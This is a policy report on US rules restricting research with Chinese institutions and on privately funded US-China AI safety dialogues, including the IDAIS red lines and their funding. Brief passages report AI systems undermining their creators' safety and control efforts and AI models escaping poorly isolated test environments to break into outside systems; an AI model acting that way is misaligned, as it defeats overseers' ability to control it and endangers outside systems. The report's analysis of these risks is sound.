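In August 2026 the department ordered audits of 30 universities. By October the universities had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to a department release reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026). Some of these actions ended relationships with institutions that were not on the list, which the department called precautionary. The universities made much the same choice as NeurIPS, but had more at stake. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) adds that the press could not establish how many of the actions involved listed institutions, and that the release did not indicate that any university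 had lost its funding.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) matters more for AI safety because it funds much of academic computer science. On 8 July 2026, NSF announced a plan in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* to bar the use of its funds for research with organisations on US restricted-party lists or with their employees. It had previously weighed each project's risks against its benefits, but now argued that no precautions were sufficient with these partners.

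The ban would also restrict the scientists themselves to some extent. The senior people on an NSF grant could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research money from it while the grant lasted. Unpaid and part-time posts would count, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*. The university also warned its staff that if a doctoral student left for a listed institute halfway through a project, her old supervisor would have to stop working with her on it. Applicants would have to certify that they complied. *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Steptoe published on Mondaq, points to possible liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

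NSF would draw on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, reminded its researchers that these lists rest on different laws, serve different purposes and carry different legal restrictions. For example, in June 2026 the Department of War added Alibaba, Baidu and dozens of others to a list of "Chinese military companies". That listing mainly prevents the department from buying from them, even indirectly, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). It does not stop an American professor from writing a paper with an Alibaba engineer, but under NSF's plan it would if NSF paid for the research. NSF is deliberately proposing to treat all the lists as one, as NeurIPS did by accident, and it is entitled to do so with its own money.

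For AI, it is too strong to say that the new US policy could bar work with nearly all Chinese research institutions, as press reports relayed in Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China* suggested. The lists contain hundreds of Chinese names, including Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China, but the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News noted that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities were not on them. This is a large gap for AI, because Tsinghua's name appeared on 390 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, more than any other institution's. Still, a cautious university may well treat an unlisted Chinese partner as a problem too.

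The ban is still only a proposal. NSF planned to introduce it in new guidance for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. After receiving more than 3,000 comments, the agency published a revised draft on 28 October and invited more. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, thanked NSF for removing several changes that FASEB's members had disliked. In early December, McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, described the package as a watered-down version of the original and reported that research groups were still asking NSF to change the parts on foreign partners.

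Broader restrictions may follow. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed rules for all federal grants that would prohibit research collaboration with entire "countries of concern", of which China is the most prominent, and so close the Tsinghua gap. The office had not issued final rules when FASEB wrote in late November. A Senate bill would forbid anyone working on a federal research award from using the money to collaborate with listed organisations or people associated with them. A House bill defines collaboration broadly enough to include visiting scholars and the joint supervision of students. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

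Such restrictions can grow, as they have in medical research. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health cut off researchers in China and five other countries from its controlled databases. By 2026, according to a report on the Chinese news site iFeng, it was telling some grantees they needed prior approval for any paper with a co-author at a foreign institution, even if all the research took place in the United States.

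Security policy may have pushed cross-border AI safety work towards philanthropy, but the broadest American bans came too late to have started the shift. Private donors were already paying for meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists in 2023 and 2024, whereas the bans date from 2025 and 2026, and several are still proposals. The bans may explain why public money stays away in future. Older requirements to disclose foreign ties, and the general anxiety that came with them, are a more likely reason for its absence in the earlier years, because they discouraged applications without forbidding anything.

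### Rules that fall on private donors

American tax law gives private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, extra duties when they fund organisations abroad. A foundation can establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity, normally with written advice from a tax specialist. Otherwise, it must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement on how the money may be used, collect reports on the spending and tell the tax authorities about it. A foundation that does neither pays a tax on the grant.

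Foreign government bodies can qualify for easier treatment, which may simplify grants to a state university. Charities that raise their money from the public escape most of these duties, although they must still make sure that their grants serve charitable purposes. A foundation can therefore give to an intermediary charity and leave it to deal with the foreign recipient. None of these rules is specific to China. The cost of compliance is mostly lawyers' fees and staff time, so it is proportionally higher for a $20,000 stipend than for a $2 million programme.

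China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, is a more serious obstacle. It puts the police in charge of foreign foundations, think tanks and other non-profits that work in mainland China. To register a permanent office there, a foreign group needs an official Chinese body as its sponsor. For a temporary project of up to a year, it can instead find a Chinese partner, such as a public institution, to get the necessary approvals and file the project with the police. Chinese organisations may not take money for activities in the mainland from a foreign group that has neither a registered office nor a filed project.

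The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals and scientific research institutes to other regulations, so an American university may find it easier than a foundation to run a workshop in Beijing, even though private money is usually assumed to move more freely. The law also gives the Chinese authorities a say in what the donor funds. Holding the meeting in Singapore avoids most of the problem, though the Chinese participants may still need their employers' permission to travel.

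### One workshop, step by step

An American charity might invite a scientist from a Chinese institute on the Entity List to a workshop in California on AI and biological weapons, with no government money involved.

The invitation is lawful because the Entity List restricts exports, and an invitation is not an export. The charity may also pay for the flight, but it should first check that neither the scientist nor the institute is a Specially Designated National (SDN). If either is, even paying for a hotel room would break the law. The US government still decides whether the scientist gets a visa.

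At the workshop, an American researcher explains a published method for testing whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. This is lawful too, because the paper is public, and public information does not become controlled again when the listener works for a listed institute. The researcher should be a little careful with questions afterwards. An answer that only restates the paper is safe, but a practical tip that she has never published and does not intend to publish may be controlled.

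She then describes unpublished results. If they come from fundamental research and she intends to publish them, the exclusion applies and she can speak freely. If her team has decided that they are too dangerous to publish, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the next question is whether they count as controlled technology. Some technology for producing dangerous pathogens needs a licence for China regardless of who receives it. A list of prompts that make a chatbot misbehave is harder to classify. But the scientist will presumably take what he learns back to his institute, which is listed, so even otherwise uncontrolled technology may need a licence. A careful lawyer would tell her to stop there, and the charity's private status wouldn't change that advice.

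Finally, the charity offers a stipend to a laboratory in China to repeat the published tests. Money is not an export, so the Entity List does not prohibit the payment, even to the listed institute. Export controls would apply if the charity also sent equipment or unpublished software. Sanctions would prohibit the payment if the laboratory or its majority owner were an SDN, and a private foundation would have to follow the tax procedures for foreign grants. The payment is otherwise legal under American law, but the Chinese law would require a registered office or a temporary filing before the laboratory could accept it, which may make the payment slow or impossible.

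Suppose that an NSF grant pays for all of this and that the planned ban has come into force. The export rules stay the same at every step, but the grant adds its own. The invitation becomes doubtful because the scientist works for a listed organisation. A one-day workshop may not count as research in collaboration, but NSF's letter does not define the phrase, and the American university would have to certify that it complied. Presenting the published method in an open lecture would probably be allowed, but planning a joint experiment around it would not. The grant could not pay for the two of them to develop the unpublished results together, even if they intended to publish everything. The stipend could go only to an unlisted laboratory, such as one at Tsinghua, and not to the listed institute.

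The Department of War could not fund the joint research if the institute is on the Section 1286 list, which is separate from the Entity List.

The hardest case combines private and federal money. Suppose the American researcher has an NSF grant for something else, and a foundation pays for her work with the listed institute. NSF's draft seems to allow this if she holds no post at the institute and takes no research money from it, because the draft forbids collaboration only on research that NSF funds. The rules for defence money are stricter. According to AAU's summary, Congress's prohibition applies to universities that collaborate with Section 1286 institutions, whereas The Vanguard USA describes a ban on spending defence funds on the collaboration itself. If AAU's reading is right, a private grant for joint work with one of these institutions could put a university's defence funding at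 risk, and a university with a large defence budget will probably refuse the grant.

### Political pressure

Political scrutiny can reach private donors even when it is aimed at someone else. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called NSF's plan "commendable and commonsense". *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he wants every federal agency to do the same. His committee has also targeted universities directly. According to United Daily News, it and the House education committee reported in September 2025 that eight of the nine joint US-China institutes they had examined had closed or were closing after the committee took an interest. One of them was the Tsinghua-Berkeley institute in Shenzhen, although Tsinghua is not on the lists.

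Enforcement adds to the pressure. In August 2026, Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' Chinese affiliations on projects for NSF and NASA, according to The Vanguard USA. A researcher who fully reports her foreign ties avoids that particular risk, but a university administrator who reads about the settlement may still conclude that it is safest to avoid Chinese collaborations altogether.

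This sort of pressure affects a foundation less than its grantees, because a foundation has no federal research grant to lose. A donor can avoid the problem by funding an independent non-profit with no federal money, which can do anything that export controls and sanctions allow. This works well for meetings, where the main costs are travel and staff, but less well for laboratory research, because many of the scientists and much of the equipment are in universities that also depend on federal funding.

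## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum now runs, have brought Chinese and Western scientists together five times since October 2023. At each meeting the participants signed a consensus statement on the dangers of advanced AI and what governments and companies should do about them.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Four scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. FAR.AI, an American safety research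 non-profit, organised the event with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's own *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

IDAIS lists 19 signatories to the first statement. Most were academics, but an official from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and a former head of the British government's AI office also signed. The signatories called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. The organisers chose the timing because they hoped to inform talks between governments.

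Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the Oxford meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum as a project within FAR.AI. It became a separate charity after a handover that ended by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined its board. Besides holding meetings, the forum now works on how Chinese and Western institutions could recognise each other's safety tests, according to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page for applicants to a research training programme.

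### How a meeting runs

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, lasted two days. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a first day in which scientists presented their research agendas, discussed possible regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second day they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company bosses, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. Later meetings were a day or two longer but began in much the same way, with discussion and then drafting. The organisers publish each statement and its signatories, but not a record of who argued for what.

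Heide also helped write a manual for such events, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). It draws lessons from handbooks on unofficial diplomacy and from earlier meetings, above all the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began discussing nuclear arms in 1957. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the report on 31 October 2023, just as news of the first dialogue came out. Guest, Aird and Heide acknowledged that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues in particular.

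The report advised organisers to invite people who would engage constructively and had good connections to the institutions that the dialogue was meant to influence. Scientists from other countries should attend too, so that the event looked less like a contest between the United States and China. Participants should be free to use what they heard without revealing who said it. When a discussion stalled, a smaller working group might be able to resolve it. The report also recommended interpreters who knew the subject, because some safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese.

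The dialogues have followed some of this advice. Canadians and Singaporeans have signed the statements along with Chinese and American scientists. Guest and colleagues suggested holding the dialogues in neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, but they have taken place twice in China, twice in England and once in Italy, and never in the United States.

The consensus statement is also somewhat at odds with their advice. They wanted participants to seek the truth together rather than negotiate, and thought a published summary could point out where the experts remained uncertain. Requiring everyone to sign a text by the end of the meeting encourages people to look for wording that nobody objects to. The Beijing and London statements contain many recommendations and almost no record of disagreement.

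### The Beijing red lines

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was the local host in 2024. The 24 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and three of BAAI's past or present leaders. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed, as did the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. No employee of a leading American AI company signed. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who ran Singapore's AI safety institute, also signed.

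They proposed five "red lines", which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out in a sentence or two each:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
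- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

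The rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is able to do, so a model that could copy itself would break the copying rule even if it never tried. This makes the rules strict, but also easier to enforce before release, since a tester can look for an ability without waiting for an accident. The first rule requires human assistance as well as approval. Read literally, it would prohibit a company from telling an AI system to design its successor and then leaving it to work alone.

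Other parts are much less precise, and a regulator would have to decide what "unduly" means in the rule on power and how large a loss is "serious". The signatories called their list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it at later meetings, so they probably meant it as a starting point for rules that others would write.

They also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, so regulators would not have to prove that they would. Countries would open their markets only to systems from places whose regulations had passed an international audit against a global standard.

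The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and called for visiting-researcher programmes and workshops across borders. So they did not want to leave the work to philanthropists. No government appears to have adopted the one-third figure.

### Venice and Shanghai

The Berggruen Institute, a privately funded think tank, co-hosted the third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024. Participants discussed how to stop anyone from crossing the Beijing lines. Their "safety assurance framework", as printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. The signatories also wanted international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, and research on how countries could check each other's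 safety claims. They called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that rivals should cooperate on it even while they compete elsewhere.

The 31 signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, a serving official from Singapore's technology regulator, and Sam Bowman, the first Anthropic employee to sign. Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the statement offered many remedies but was relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. That criticism is fair of the Venice text alone, though the earlier Beijing statement had listed the dangers.

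At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants stated that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control, and gave examples. Such behavior comes close to the fifth Beijing red line. The participants asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and wanted red lines that an international body could verify. They also urged researchers to design systems to be safe from the start instead of adding protections later.

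The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, co-hosted the meeting. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attended but is not among the 32 signatories on IDAIS's list, although two of his researchers are. Two signatories came from a research academy under China's industry ministry. People from BAAI and Zhipu had signed in Beijing and Venice, but nobody from either signed this time. The US government had put both organizations on the Entity List a few months earlier. The listing did not prohibit them from taking part, and a change of host could equally explain their absence.

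### The London warning

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, held the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the meeting's statement in Chinese and English. All four founders signed it.

In London the scientists wrote mainly about people who would use AI to attack others, whereas earlier dialogues had paid most attention to AI systems that escape human control. They predicted that within a year "non-state actors with minimal capacity", such as individuals and criminal gangs, would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. Attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies or electricity grids once took weeks of specialist labour, and the scientists warned that far more people could now carry them out.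 They thought that some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could still prevent damage on the scale of a whole society.

The scientists' first priority was to strengthen the computer systems behind essential services. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. A legal agreement would enforce this, since the scientists did not think voluntary promises were enough. During the delay, defenders of computer systems would get early access to the model and could fix the weaknesses it found. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. The scientists also asked countries to share information about AI-enabled attacks.

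The scientists expected the same pattern in biology a little later. They reported that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to beating them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. Most of this evidence comes from written tasks, and growing a virus also takes hands-on laboratory skill. The scientists claimed only that, by mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

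They wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen the sequences customers order, and governments to make this screening mandatory. They asked developers to research ways of removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data, at least for open-weight models, and then to use them. Until better defences exist, only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, would get the most hazardous biological tools and data. Government testers would get early access to models that might help people make biological weapons, so that companies would not be the only judges of their own products.

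Guest and colleagues had advised against dwelling on military uses of AI, including cyberattacks, because discussing national security tends to make people think about how to beat the other side. The London participants avoided this problem by concentrating on criminals and terrorists, whom both the US and Chinese governments have reason to fear. As a result, the statement does not deal with cyberattacks by governments, which are presumably a large part of what each fears from the other.

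Most of the requests are for coordination. Each leading country would build its own capacity to test models, so American testers would not need to show Chinese testers their methods. Only the sharing of attack information clearly requires the two sides to work together. Access to unreleased models can be difficult to get even between allies. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access for safety testing, and lifted the block only in October 2026.

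The official Chinese translation gets two figures wrong. The scientists wrote in English that trillions of dollars and millions of lives were at stake, but the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The argument does not depend on these figures, but the discrepancy shows that two groups can sign what is meant to be the same statement and read different numbers in it.

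### Who paid for the meetings

Three private funders have published grants to the Safe AI Forum. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made two grants for the forum's "work on AI policy". Jaan Tallinn also made two, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of grants. One of them came from a committee that looks for projects to support instead of waiting for applications, and is also listed in the fund's *Initiative Committee*. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which a founder of Hewlett-Packard set up, lists two more under *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the charity's legal name.

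| Funder | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Before its change of name in late 2025 | $1,167,513 | The forum's work on AI policy |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $580,000 | General support of the forum, paid through FAR.AI |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of the dialogues |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | The dialogues |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for the dialogues |

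These grants total about $2.7 million. Only $950,000 of this was specifically for the dialogues, and the forum could spend the rest on its staff's research and other projects. The full sum equals less than 1% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The grants don't show who paid for the Oxford meeting in 2023, and FAR.AI's announcement lists partners but no donors.

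Donors mostly pay the costs that arise only because a meeting takes place, including the organisers' wages, flights, hotels, interpreters and venue hire. None of the grant descriptions breaks the money down by item.

The participants' employers pay their salaries whether or not they go to Venice, and many of those employers are public. Russell works for a state university in California, Bengio for one in Quebec, and Yao, Zhang and several other signatories for Tsinghua. The employers' direct contribution is small. If all 32 signatories in Shanghai attended for four days, their employers gave up 128 working days, about half a working year for one person. But public money had also funded much of the research that made these people worth inviting, which no foundation could have done with $2.7 million.

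The Chinese hosts are harder to classify as funders. BAAI receives money from the central government and the city of Beijing, as Guest and colleagues noted, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is also state-backed. The announcements do not specify what either contributed. A host might pay for the venue and local staff, or only lend its name and contact the relevant officials. If BAAI paid for the hotel in Beijing, the Chinese state helped pay for a dialogue that people usually describe as philanthropic.

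The Safe AI Forum can reasonably be called privately funded, as far as published grants show. That description is only partly true of the dialogues as a whole, and less true of the two meetings in China than of the one in Venice, where the co-host was also private. Governments have also taken part without visibly paying. Singaporean officials signed in Beijing and Venice, which makes the meetings a little more official than their usual label, "Track II", implies, and Chinese officials received the scientists twice.

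Nothing suggests that the organisers asked a Western government for money and were blocked by a rule. They may not have wanted government money. Guest and colleagues recommended funders with no strong ties to a political party and no reputation for being especially hostile or friendly towards either country. A grant from the US State Department would make Chinese scientists wonder whether the meeting served the US government. But private money does not guarantee neutrality. The Pugwash Conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because one of their main donors, the businessman Cyrus Eaton, had a reputation for sympathy with communism.

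The series has continued after one donor apparently left. Tallinn is listed as the donor for two grants in 2024, but the forum does not appear in the fund's main rounds for 2025 or 2026. Meetings still took place in both years, with Packard as a new donor, although the forum may have saved some of the earlier money. Packard halved its grant in 2026, and each of its grants covers only 12 months. If Coefficient Giving also left, the founders could still talk by phone, and a Chinese institute could probably afford to host them. But Western scientists would find the series much less attractive if only Chinese state-backed institutes paid for it.

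### Access and influence

The dialogues have given Western scientists some access to the Chinese government. They presented their statement to senior officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai. FAR.AI reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but it does not name them, and officials would be expected to show enthusiasm when meeting distinguished foreign guests. Both meetings had state-backed local hosts. Donors could pay to bring Hinton to Shanghai, but getting officials to attend probably depended on the hosts.

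The organisers report nothing comparable in Washington. In Venice the scientists met a group of policymakers, along with Mary Robinson. Chinese accounts of the London meeting mention no officials. Contact has continued between meetings, and in March 2026 Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua to discuss safety research, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

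The statements' effect on policy is much harder to find. Brian Tse, the head of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, called for international red lines at the official AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue. He signed the Shanghai statement the following year. People in the same circles were evidently discussing the idea, but Tse could have reached it without the dialogues. The American and Chinese leaders did agree in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but that limit is not one of the five Beijing red lines.

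It is hard to tell whether the dialogues influenced two government actions in 2026. In June the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies warned that AI might overwhelm cyber defences within months, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reports. Their warning closely resembles the London one of two months earlier, but the agencies have their own sources on hacking and probably didn't need to hear about it from a scientists' meeting. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold official talks about AI, as *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports. Hendrycks himself signed the Shanghai statement. The five rounds of unofficial talks may have prepared the ground for the official ones, but coming first is not enough to show that they did.

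The London forecast is testable because the year it allowed ends in April 2027. The most prominent incidents in the following months were of a different kind. According to CNA, AI models got out of poorly isolated test environments and broke into outside systems. The London scientists had placed loss of control among the dangers that would come after cyberattacks and biological misuse. Whether these incidents count as loss of control is disputed. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, regards them mainly as engineering failures.

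### Independence, weak promises and familiar names

The Chinese signatories may not be able to speak freely, since several work for state institutions and Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry. Guest and colleagues largely accepted this concern. They expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American ones, and thought this might limit what the Chinese participants could say and affect how others understood them, but they did not see it as a reason to exclude them. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had been in much the same position. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, so this is probably the closest thing to a reply from an organiser.

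Close ties to officials are also useful, because a scientist they trust can carry a message to them. A dialogue that admitted only dissidents would have no influence in Beijing. The statements also suggest that the Chinese signatories are not mere spokesmen. In London, Yao and Zhang endorsed delays for dangerous open-weight models, even though many leading Chinese companies release open-weight models. However, outsiders don't know what the participants left out of the drafts so that everyone would sign.

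The statements are also not binding. Zhang Peng could agree in Beijing that developers should spend a third of their research budgets on safety without committing Zhipu to spend anything. Guest and colleagues warned that trust would suffer if participants overestimated one another's power over their employers. They expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants' private conversations with their own institutions after they returned home. A published statement would have the more modest effect of letting people in each country know that experts in the other were also worried, which would weaken the argument that safety measures are pointless because the rival will never adopt them.

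This reply is reasonable, but if it is right, the dialogues are hard to judge, because their main effect would be in conversations that outsiders never hear about. The think tank that published the report is not disinterested either, since Tallinn gave it $183,000 in 2024, the year he paid for the dialogues.

The complaint that the same people sign every time is exaggerated, but it is becoming more accurate. Of the 58 people who signed at least one of the first four statements, 30 signed only once and six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Heide and Gleave, who help to run the series. Eleven of the 24 signatories in Beijing had signed before, as had 21 of the 32 in Shanghai.

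Guest and colleagues pointed out that organisers have to choose between meeting new people and getting to know existing participants better. Familiarity seems valuable, because the American and Chinese experts in the nuclear talks needed three to five years before they spoke frankly. But with each new statement from the same core group, a minister learns less about what scientists in general believe. A statement from a larger group is better evidence of that. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents.

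## Unofficial US-China policy dialogues on AI

Former officials and security experts from the United States and China meet to discuss AI, mostly in private, and brief their governments afterwards. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one such dialogue, on AI and national security, since 2019.

### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

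Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, paid for the start of the talks. The Berggruen Institute later co-hosted the scientists' meeting in Venice. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a Founders Pledge paper, lists a further $100,000 from Founders Pledge, which also helped to rescue the nuclear talks with China. Tsinghua is a state university, so Chinese public money presumably pays the salaries of the hosts in Beijing.

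The participants are experts and former officials. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman take part for Brookings. Hass handled China policy in the Obama White House, and Edelman worked on technology and foreign policy in government. Their Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, Edelman said that the dialogue was based on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other.

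Neither government takes part officially, but Founders Pledge points out that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission, and that each side expects the other to report back to its government. It therefore finds the distinction between Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues of little use.

The charity learned how such meetings usually go by interviewing organisers, participants and policymakers. The organisers book hotel and conference rooms for about a week and brief their own side beforehand. In the formal sessions, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the party line. They speak more candidly at dinner or in the bar, where eavesdropping is harder and nobody has to state an official position on the record. Afterwards the organisers debrief their delegation, discuss which claims to believe, and brief officials at home.

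Founders Pledge concludes that good hotels, business-class flights and subsidised drinks may be worth paying for, because they attract senior people and encourage frank talk. This may well be right, though much of the evidence comes from participants in the dialogues, who would benefit from the spending.

Progress in these dialogues is uneven. Hass told Brookings that some meetings seem to achieve nothing but are followed by a sudden improvement. A donor who pays for one meeting and then asks for results could easily give up too early.

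The dialogue has published fairly little in seven years. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed the scientists' Beijing statement, and John Allen, a retired American general who used to run Brookings, issued a joint statement on AI. The two sides have also worked on common definitions of terms such as "autonomy", because a limit on "autonomous" weapons means little if one government takes the word to mean weapons that choose their own targets and the other takes it to mean weapons that only steer themselves. Negotiators in the nuclear talks took four or five years to agree on terms like these.

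In 2026 the work has turned to non-state actors. According to Edelman, both countries fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. The London scientists had chosen the same subject that spring.

### Geneva, May 2024

The dialogue had been going for more than four years when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The official talks gave it a chance to be useful, but the claims for its contribution are modest. Founders Pledge thought that the shared definitions "may influence" the official talks. It also quotes Brookings as promising to continue its own dialogue alongside the official one, look for areas where the two countries could work together, and inform the public about the risks.

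Hass told Brookings that the official meeting was "shambolic" because the diplomats had not prepared it properly and the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they might achieve. Neither he nor Edelman claimed in that conversation that their dialogue had shaped the meeting.

His account is a little awkward for unofficial diplomacy, which is partly meant to let each side know what the other expects. But diplomats are responsible for agreeing on an agenda, and a government can ignore what former officials tell it about the topics China wants to discuss.

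### Why no government pays for it

An American agency that wanted to fund the Brookings dialogue could probably do so legally, so the American rules on foreign research partners do not explain the reliance on private money. Tsinghua is not on the lists that the National Science Foundation plans to use, and a policy discussion needs no controlled technology. The Defense Department also funded nuclear talks with China for fifteen years.

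Founders Pledge says governments leave such work to outsiders partly for ordinary reasons: diplomacy is underfunded, officials spend their time on whatever is urgent, and talking to a rival can be politically damaging. The organisers may also prefer to do without public money. Edelman sees an advantage in governments being able to disown whatever the participants come up with. That would be harder if the governments had paid for the meeting.

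A privately funded dialogue can still be mistaken for an influence operation, so Founders Pledge would ideally like donors to come from neutral countries. But Minderoo is from Australia, an American ally, and Berggruen is based in California. Founders Pledge also suggests that donors form coalitions to reduce suspicion.

In the charity's experience, a session costs between $100,000 and $300,000, so its grant to Brookings covers one session at most. A large think tank could probably replace that much money if one donor left. But as with the nuclear talks, more funding would not help if Beijing refused permission to attend.

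### INHR, Carnegie and the total

Founders Pledge also gave €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks that INHR, a non-profit, organised with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The American participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Another participant, also a former official, said that people like him and Shanahan could "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues, and he hoped the Chinese side did the same. The INHR talks can thus reach government through personal contacts, without officials taking part.

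A third grant, of $100,000, went to Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (The Endowment, a think tank, is separate from the Carnegie Corporation, the foundation that supports the Pacific Forum.) Founders Pledge describes the Brookings and INHR meetings as AI dialogues but calls Carnegie's only a "U.S.-China dialogue", so some of that money may not have been for AI. The Endowment also uses part of a separate $2.4 million grant to run talks that include Russia.

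The three smaller grants total a little over $300,000. Founders Pledge has estimated that philanthropists give between $1 million and $4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. As worded, the estimate covers unofficial talks on any subject with any rival, so AI accounts for only part of it. It excludes government funding. Even $4 million is less than 1% of what private funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

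At the charity's prices, that money would pay for three to forty sessions a year. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose head signed the scientists' Shanghai statement, has counted 12 dialogues. If each met once a year, they would cost $1.2 million to $3.6 million a year in total, which fits the estimate well. The match is partly luck, because the two organisations were counting different things, but neither figure looks implausible.

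### How a conversation could change a policy

Suppose an American at one of these meetings learns that Chinese scientists are worried about a particular danger. For this to affect American policy, she has to tell an official, the official has to believe her, the information has to still seem credible when compared with what the intelligence agencies already think, and then somebody with authority has to decide to act on it. The same has to happen in Beijing if the policy needs both countries.

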